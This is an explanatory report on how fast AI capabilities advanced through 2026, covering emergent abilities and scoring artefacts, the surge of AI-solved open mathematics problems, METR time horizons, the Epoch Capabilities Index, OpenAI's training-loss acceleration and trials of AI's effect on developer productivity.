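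But measuring jumps in years makes them very hard to find in a fast-moving field. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a ten-year jump would take 30 doublings at once, an improvement of about a billionfold. A sudden hundredfold improvement would be only a little over two years ahead of trend, so AI Impacts wouldn't record it. The low base rate is decent evidence against an AI system arriving decades ahead of trend, but it's nearly useless for judging a jump of two or three years, which would be enough to upset most people's plans.

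In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas, might be an exception. It put the default chance of a large jump quite low and found the arguments for treating AGI differently "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

### Emergent abilities

Language models gave researchers a new reason to expect jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On short arithmetic problems, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero regardless of their training compute, but a version with 13 billion parameters did far better. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in dozens of tasks.

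Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit usually scores zero, the same as gibberish. When they gave partial credit for answers close to the right one, performance rose smoothly with model size. In a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave little or no credit for near misses. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing strict enough scoring rules.

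To see how all-or-nothing scoring does this, suppose a task has 50 steps, the AI has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 93% | 46.5 | 2.7% |
| 96% | 48 | 13% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

As accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the average number of correct steps goes up by only a tenth, but the AI goes from almost never completing the task to completing it about 60% of the time. (Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the table is too pessimistic about any given accuracy.)

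The scoring objection explains a lot, but not everything. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities appear only once a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Two studies from 2025 help explain why jumps are still hard to predict. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small model from different random starting points. At some sizes, some copies learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share of copies that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily have seen what looked like a sudden breakthrough. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed attempts to use smaller models' scores on particular tasks to predict those of larger models, and found that a simple trend fitted well in only 39% of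 cases.

So a sudden rise in a score is poor evidence of a sudden change in the model. The rise can still matter a great deal to users, because some work, such as a bridge design or a tax return, is useful only if all of it is right.

### Mathematics in 2026

A proof is an all-or-nothing task with many steps, and mathematics is where AI's results have changed most abruptly. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath has four tiers, of which Tier 4 is the hardest. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5%. In September 2026, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to tell the best models apart. (OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath's four tiers, according to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*.)

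That rise doesn't require a jump in ability. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 of solving each problem, and 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1. If the odds had doubled every six weeks or so, the score would have been roughly 59% halfway between the two dates. This would be extremely fast progress, but at a steady rate. Problems of similar difficulty also tend to be solved at around the same time, so any benchmark made of them will quickly go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved.

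The same model did much worse on a harder benchmark in the same month. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

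That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

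The broadest count is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). Damon Binder, who studies AI risk at Coefficient Giving, ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and recorded when each was resolved and whether people, AI or both had done it. In the six months to early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. AI was involved in 88 of the 95 problems in the top 300 resolved during 2026, according to *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026), a blog post on Binder's study. At the earlier pace, progress on that scale would have taken about 25 years.

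If we treat those six months as a single event, the mathematical results came about 24 years early. By AI Impacts' standards, that is a discontinuity, though not a large one. But the results came from more than one company over several months, so faster progress in mathematics describes them better than a single jump.

The count is a rough measure. Mentions in papers measure a problem's fame, which is only loosely related to its difficulty or importance, and the Riemann hypothesis counts the same as any other entry. AI companies also have a strong incentive to work on famous problems, so the pace of mathematics as a whole may have risen less than the pace at the top of the list. The count also depends on how partial results are treated. In ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models ranked by importance, 243 of the 500 entries are open problems with special cases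 solved.

Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October release alone contained apparent proofs for 90 of the problems on that list. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, made up only 21% of the results in OpenAI's release. In Binder's top 300, they were a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

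### Why the results came all at once

AI could improve at mathematics for years without solving any famous open problems, because people had already solved everything within its reach. Once it surpassed experts on some kinds of problem, decades' worth of unsolved ones came within reach at the same time. Similarly, planes set no records for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly all the way across, and then they beat every ship.

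There were earlier signs that AI was approaching this point. Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that three years earlier AI couldn't reliably add two numbers, and that a year earlier it had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The first unsolved problems that AI solved were modest. Many were obscure Erdős problems that, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved the first problem in another of Epoch AI's benchmarks of unsolved mathematics, three other models, including ones from Google and Anthropic, could also solve it at least some of the time, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. It looks as if the whole field was approaching a threshold, with no system far ahead. When Epoch AI introduced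 that benchmark in *FrontierMath*, it had predicted that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved.

Cheap computation and automatic checking made the burst bigger. In the 50-step example above, an AI with 90% accuracy on each step succeeds about once in 200 attempts. But if it makes 100 independent attempts and a proof checker rejects the incorrect ones, it has about a 40% chance of producing a correct proof. OpenAI posed its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost about the same, OpenAI could have run most of the project for between $400,000 and $4 million.

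A list of successes is weak evidence of the ability behind it. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how much computing they used or how much human experts helped. A company could double its list of solved problems by improving its model or by running the same model on twice as many problems. Progress in the underlying ability may well have sped up in 2026, as it seems to have done on capability indices after reasoning models arrived, but a count of solved problems can't establish that.

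The change is still abrupt for mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought that one of OpenAI's results, a partial form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis weeks later. Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, which suggests that at least some of the proofs recombine known ideas, but he was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". Litt expects the profession to need radical rethinking. Outside mathematics, much less has changed so far. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some of their ideas to have practical value eventually.

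It is also unclear whether the new pace will last. Another six months like the last would leave about a third of Binder's top 100 unsolved, and a year or so would use up the list. The remaining problems may be much harder, in which case the pace would drop even if AI kept improving. Tao (2026) worries that people are using up good open problems as if they were a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi, but very few problems teach mathematicians anything when they are solved. If he is right, part of the 2026 burst came from clearing a backlog, which can happen only once.

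AI research could cross a similar threshold. A company may have to supervise its AI closely until the AI can complete whole projects reliably, so a smooth rise in reliability could abruptly change how much research the company hands over to it. But mathematicians had already written down thousands of precise problems, whereas choosing questions and getting enough chips for experiments could still slow AI research.

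## Trends in benchmark scores and training loss

The number of open problems that AI has solved depends partly on which problems companies choose and how many attempts they pay for. To judge the pace of progress, researchers prefer to measure every model the same way and plot the results by release date. The best-known measures are METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Time horizons and ECI began to rise faster in 2024. OpenAI's training loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but ECI didn't speed up at the same time, and researchers disagree about why.

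### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled people to carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. They succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the AI's time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose *h* is five hours and β is 0.86. The AI then completes about 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that the 80% horizon is more useful for work that requires greater reliability.

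METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so an AI with a five-hour time horizon may finish, or fail, a five-hour task in ten minutes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR defended this measure on the grounds that AI agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together. In that first study, the time horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

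Most of the tasks behind those results took people eight hours or less, according to a METR (2026) progress report, so they were going to become too easy for models. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The method stayed the same, but the recent doubling time came out at about four months. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP podcast, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

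The doubling time of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as a task's exact length, which ignores failed attempts and tasks that nobody finished. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for these uncertainties. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

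This makes sense, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons are wrong by that factor too and the slope doesn't change. An error that grows with the length of the task is more worrying. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

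Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

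In 2023 and 2024, leading models passed through the range where horizons are easy to double, so their horizons probably grew faster than their underlying ability did. Horizons later grew even faster, although doublings had become harder. Fithian's correction therefore doesn't explain away the acceleration, and if anything makes it look larger.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which ranges from almost no improvement over the central estimate for Opus 4.5 to a nearly 14-fold one.

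The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's tasks. To find the length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length or longer. It had few, and it had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. Passing or failing a handful of tasks near the top of the range can therefore change the estimate a great deal. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the problem predates Opus 4.6, since the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though the models were released 15 months apart. METR's chart shows trends over several years much more reliably than changes in the last quarter.

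Adding longer tasks is expensive. To time a one-month task properly, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a month each, and some of them would fail. By the time it had finished, the task might be too easy for newer models.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the tests considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

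A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, but only an expert can judge whether a research idea is good, and experts are slow and disagree with one another. This makes it harder to tell whether a feedback loop is forming, because choosing what to research is one of the jobs AI would have to take over.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. Understanding AI describes a typical case, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't been trained on the answers can't score much above 93%. This is why scores rose only 3.8 points between 2023 and 2025, even though AI was improving quickly.

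ECI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method gives each model an ability score, and gives each benchmark a difficulty score and a number for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It chooses the values that best fit all the results at once. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that this works even when most models have taken only some of the tests.

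Suppose model A gets half the questions right on an easy benchmark and model B gets 80%, so B's odds of success are four times A's. On a harder benchmark, B gets 20% and model C gets 50%, so C's odds are four times B's. If both benchmarks separate models equally sharply, C is as far above B as B is above A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The points have no inherent meaning beyond that, so going from 130 to 140 and going from 150 to 160 don't necessarily represent equal gains in intelligence. Linear growth in ECI also doesn't mean that AI's effects on the world grow linearly. One estimate is that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, in which case linear growth in ECI would correspond to exponential growth in effective compute.

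### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index it built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a pair of independent lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), a line that could bend once if the data favoured it, and five curves that accelerated continuously. The most extreme of these five was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

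Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later models, because a more flexible curve can always fit past data more closely. It fitted each curve to the early models only and measured the prediction error over the next six months, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It then left out individual data points to see whether the ranking of the curves depended on them.

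The single straight line predicted poorly on ECI, time horizons and mathematics. The pair of lines did best across the three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Several of the accelerating curves fit individual measures about as well, so the test can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies haven't focused on training models to work under those limits. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too few to reveal a bend. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is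 harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The exact cause of the bend is also unclear. Around the time the first reasoning models came out, companies started letting models use more computing power to answer each question and did much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's split into reasoning and non-reasoning models can't separate the effects of these two changes. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that growth in ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in time horizons by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend in ECI, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

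### A step or a steeper slope?

Suppose an index rises by 1.2 points a month, close to the recent rate of ECI. In one scenario, a company releases a model six points above the trend, and the index then keeps rising at 1.2 points a month. In a second scenario, there is no jump, but the rate doubles to 2.4 points a month. Both scenarios reach the same score after five months, and after ten months the second is six points ahead.

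Models released right after the break and long after it are the most useful for distinguishing these two scenarios, since those released in between can fit either. The score of a recent model has a margin of error of about three points either way. If the slope rose from 14 to 20 points a year, a three-point gap would take six months to appear, and anyone relying on one or two models could easily miss it.

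The choice of start date can matter even more. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with six for the best non-reasoning models. Within the reasoning era, different pairs of record-setting models give very different impressions:

| From | To | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 |
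| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 14.9 |
| o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 18.2 |

Progress appears perfectly steady in the top two rows but appears to nearly double in speed in the bottom two. Both comparisons use the same table of scores and end with the same model. The difference comes mostly from o1, which came three months after o1-mini and scored six points higher. Starting with o1 leaves out that gain and makes 2025 look slow. Fitting a line to all the models avoids most of this problem, though a few unusual scores can still change its slope.

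Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, about a point above a line that starts at o1-mini and rises by 14 points a year. No model that Epoch AI scored between then and the beginning of August beat it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers also found no bend in early 2026 in either ECI or the METR Capability Index, a similar index of their own. ECI is therefore good evidence of one acceleration in 2024, but little evidence of a second one across the industry.

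The trend may differ between companies. After METR's audit of Anthropic, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend didn't accelerate until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. If coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, it's odd that OpenAI had a similar one before its own agents were any good. nostalgebraist suspects that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

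In Epoch AI's scores, whether progress appears to have accelerated can depend on a single model release. Anthropic's best models gained 13.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 in May 2026, they gained 15 points a year, only slightly faster. If the second period ends instead with Claude Fable 5, which came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, the rate is 23 points a year.

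The same problem affects Anthropic's internal version of ECI, which METR used in its audit. dprkay (2026) redrew the ECI chart in *dprkay's Shortform* with different models included, and a jump with the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the data quite well.

### Training loss

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated. The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the next word is "chocolate", the researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate". They average this over a large body of text to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the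 loss would be 0.51.

Benchmark scores hit a ceiling once the questions become easy, and they can jump because a scoring rule gives no credit for near misses. Training loss avoids both problems. Companies rarely publish it because it reveals the quality of their base models to competitors. But on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's training-loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that AI developers need a shared measure of progress.

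*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. It fits two straight lines to the models' losses, with a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. If a model gave a token a 50% chance, a year of progress at the old rate would raise that to about 51%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to about 58%.

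Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to training compute, make the change even more surprising. Each doubling of compute typically lowers loss by slightly less than the doubling before, so a company that doubles its effective compute at a steady rate should see loss fall more and more slowly. For loss to fall seven times as fast, doublings have to come at least seven times as often. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow more than a hundredfold a year. It's hard to believe any company could keep that up for long.

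Techkoll reports that METR's researchers found loss fell between four and ten times as fast in 2026, depending on how they fitted the trend. The exact multiple is uncertain because a line with one bend has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend), and there are only about a dozen models from which to estimate them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. But GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, did about as well as GPT-5.5 did 14 months later. A chart of OpenAI's best loss to date would therefore show a big drop in early 2025 and no further drop until the spring of 2026, while a line through all the models would spread the improvement out differently.

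Some of the curve's flatness may be a measurement artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to guess, and a better model could have the same loss per token. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, progress before 2026 would look too slow, but the tokenizer change couldn't have caused the fall in 2026, since it happened two years earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

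Training a model on more code also usually makes it better at predicting OpenAI's code, but not necessarily at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that can still produce gains.

### Why loss and ECI disagree

OpenAI's finished products apparently didn't suddenly start improving much faster, at least on ECI, though one would expect them to if its base models had. The best explanation so far is that ECI also depends on something loss doesn't measure.

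Models can become more capable with little change in training loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point from Anthropic's side in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where large-scale reinforcement learning produced big increases in capability and almost no change in loss.

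On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, Techkoll reports. A model that reasons well over a long answer can beat one that predicts text better but reasons badly. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better reasoning until late 2025 and more from pretraining afterwards. If reasoning added 10 ECI points in 2025 and 2 in 2026, while pretraining added 4 in 2025 and 12 in 2026, ECI would rise by 14 points in both years, but loss would fall much faster in the second. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

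If they're right, ECI's straight line is partly a coincidence, made up of separate bursts that happened to follow one another, as long-running trends in technology often are. The line would continue only if companies kept finding new sources of improvement, and it would steepen if two bursts came at once.

### Better algorithms or more computing power?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a company needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute required halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves fourfold a year, or a halving every six months. A study by Hans Gundlach and others used the falling prices of openly available models to estimate a threefold improvement a year, or a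 halving every seven and a half months. The three estimates are fairly close, although Amodei's is a guess and the other two come from different kinds of data.

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the number of operations.

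Claude Fable 5 scores 36 ECI points more than GPT-4. At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, that is eight doublings, or about 250 times as much. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a model as good as Fable 5 took 10²⁶ operations to train, five times as many as GPT-4, better methods would account for the remaining factor of roughly 50. That works out to a little over threefold a year between March 2023 and June 2026, which agrees well with the published estimates.

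Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies need it to find and test algorithms. If the algorithmic gains came from running more and more experiments, then rising compute helped produce them.

### Could the acceleration be temporary?

**Reinforcement learning may have been a one-time gain.** When the first reasoning models appeared, companies used far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. They could therefore increase it very quickly until it made up a large share of total compute, after which it could grow no faster than the total. This is a good reason to expect the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow. So far it hasn't, at least on ECI, where reasoning models have improved at roughly the same pace for nearly two years. But pretraining may have become the main source of improvement in 2026, in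 which case the gains from reinforcement learning could have faded without a visible slowdown on the index.

**OpenAI may have been catching up.** gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. On this account, OpenAI then applied its backlog of ideas, used the chips it had accumulated and produced a series of much better models within months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation that any other has to improve on.

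Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, gives some support to the idea that OpenAI was catching up. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic's curve also bends less in 2026, as one would expect if OpenAI had more catching up to do. But according to Techkoll, METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, which a backlog at OpenAI can't explain. The two companies use different test data, so the sizes of the bends can't be compared directly. Catching up seems to mean that a large part of the sevenfold increase won't last, though some real acceleration may remain.

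**Companies may be buying progress with unsustainable spending.** A model performs better if it is larger or runs for longer on each question, but it also costs more. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, because a chart by release date doesn't show whether gains came from better methods or bigger budgets. Kaplan's figures make enormous training runs an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's progress, but they don't rule out heavier spending on running the models.

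Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* includes a simple test of whether the cost of running AI on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and an AI does a five-hour task for $50, a tenth of the human price. If the horizon doubles to ten hours and the AI's cost doubles to $100, the AI still costs a tenth as much as the person. If its cost instead quadruples with every doubling of the horizon, it becomes more expensive than the person after four doublings, and most customers would stop paying. Redwood Research concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on such unsustainable spending.

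**The tests may be too tidy.** METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs don't. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to using a chart of software tasks to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's researchers had already rated how messy each task was in their 2025 paper. They found that AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. That is a fair answer about the speed of progress within METR's tests, but even the messy tasks in those tests are much neater than ordinary work.

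ECI scores don't help establish the level of ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts them into time horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times as long as his central estimate from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks.

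## What experiments and records of real work show

Benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work, so a steep trend on benchmarks could overstate how much AI helps people do their jobs. Researchers can check this by running experiments in which people work with and without AI, or by examining company records. So far, they have found that AI does a fast-growing share of the work, but people finish only a little more than they used to.

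### Trials with software developers

The best-known experiment is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Otherwise, developers would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, which would have made AI look more helpful than it was. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

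In the trial reported in *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before the trial, they expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had reduced it by 20%.

That result is out of date because the models in the trial are several generations old. But it's still the best reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity, since professionals who had just done the work got the direction of the effect wrong.

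Other experiments with early AI tools found gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) discusses METR's trial alongside three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. The less experienced developers gained the most. This fits METR's result, since a developer who knows a project well may take longer to explain a job to an AI and check its work than to do the job.

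METR began a second trial in August 2025, with better AI tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit.

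METR's study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse.

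Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. AI then saves 15% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR measures no saving.

Timing tasks had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. The paper uses assumptions that tend to raise the estimate, and doesn't present it as a best guess.

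This problem will get worse as AI improves, because the people who gain the most from AI are the least willing to work without it. METR has considered running shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole experiment. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer of the keenest AI users would sign up.

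A small comparison from October 2026, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, suggests that good tools alone aren't enough to improve developers' work. Developers at a robotics company tried coding agents on two separate days. They did at least as well with agents as without on both days for only one task, which consisted of highly repetitive code. By the second day the gap in code quality had narrowed, but the gap in whether the code worked mostly hadn't. The developers were new to agents, and two days is hardly enough time to learn a new way of working, so this is better evidence about the difficulty of switching than about what agents can do.

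### What OpenAI's records show

None of those trials covered people who build frontier AI models. The main evidence about them is what their employers publish. In November 2026, OpenAI released new figures on how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two lengths of task.

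| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Such uneven progress could produce a temporary burst of growth rather than lasting acceleration.

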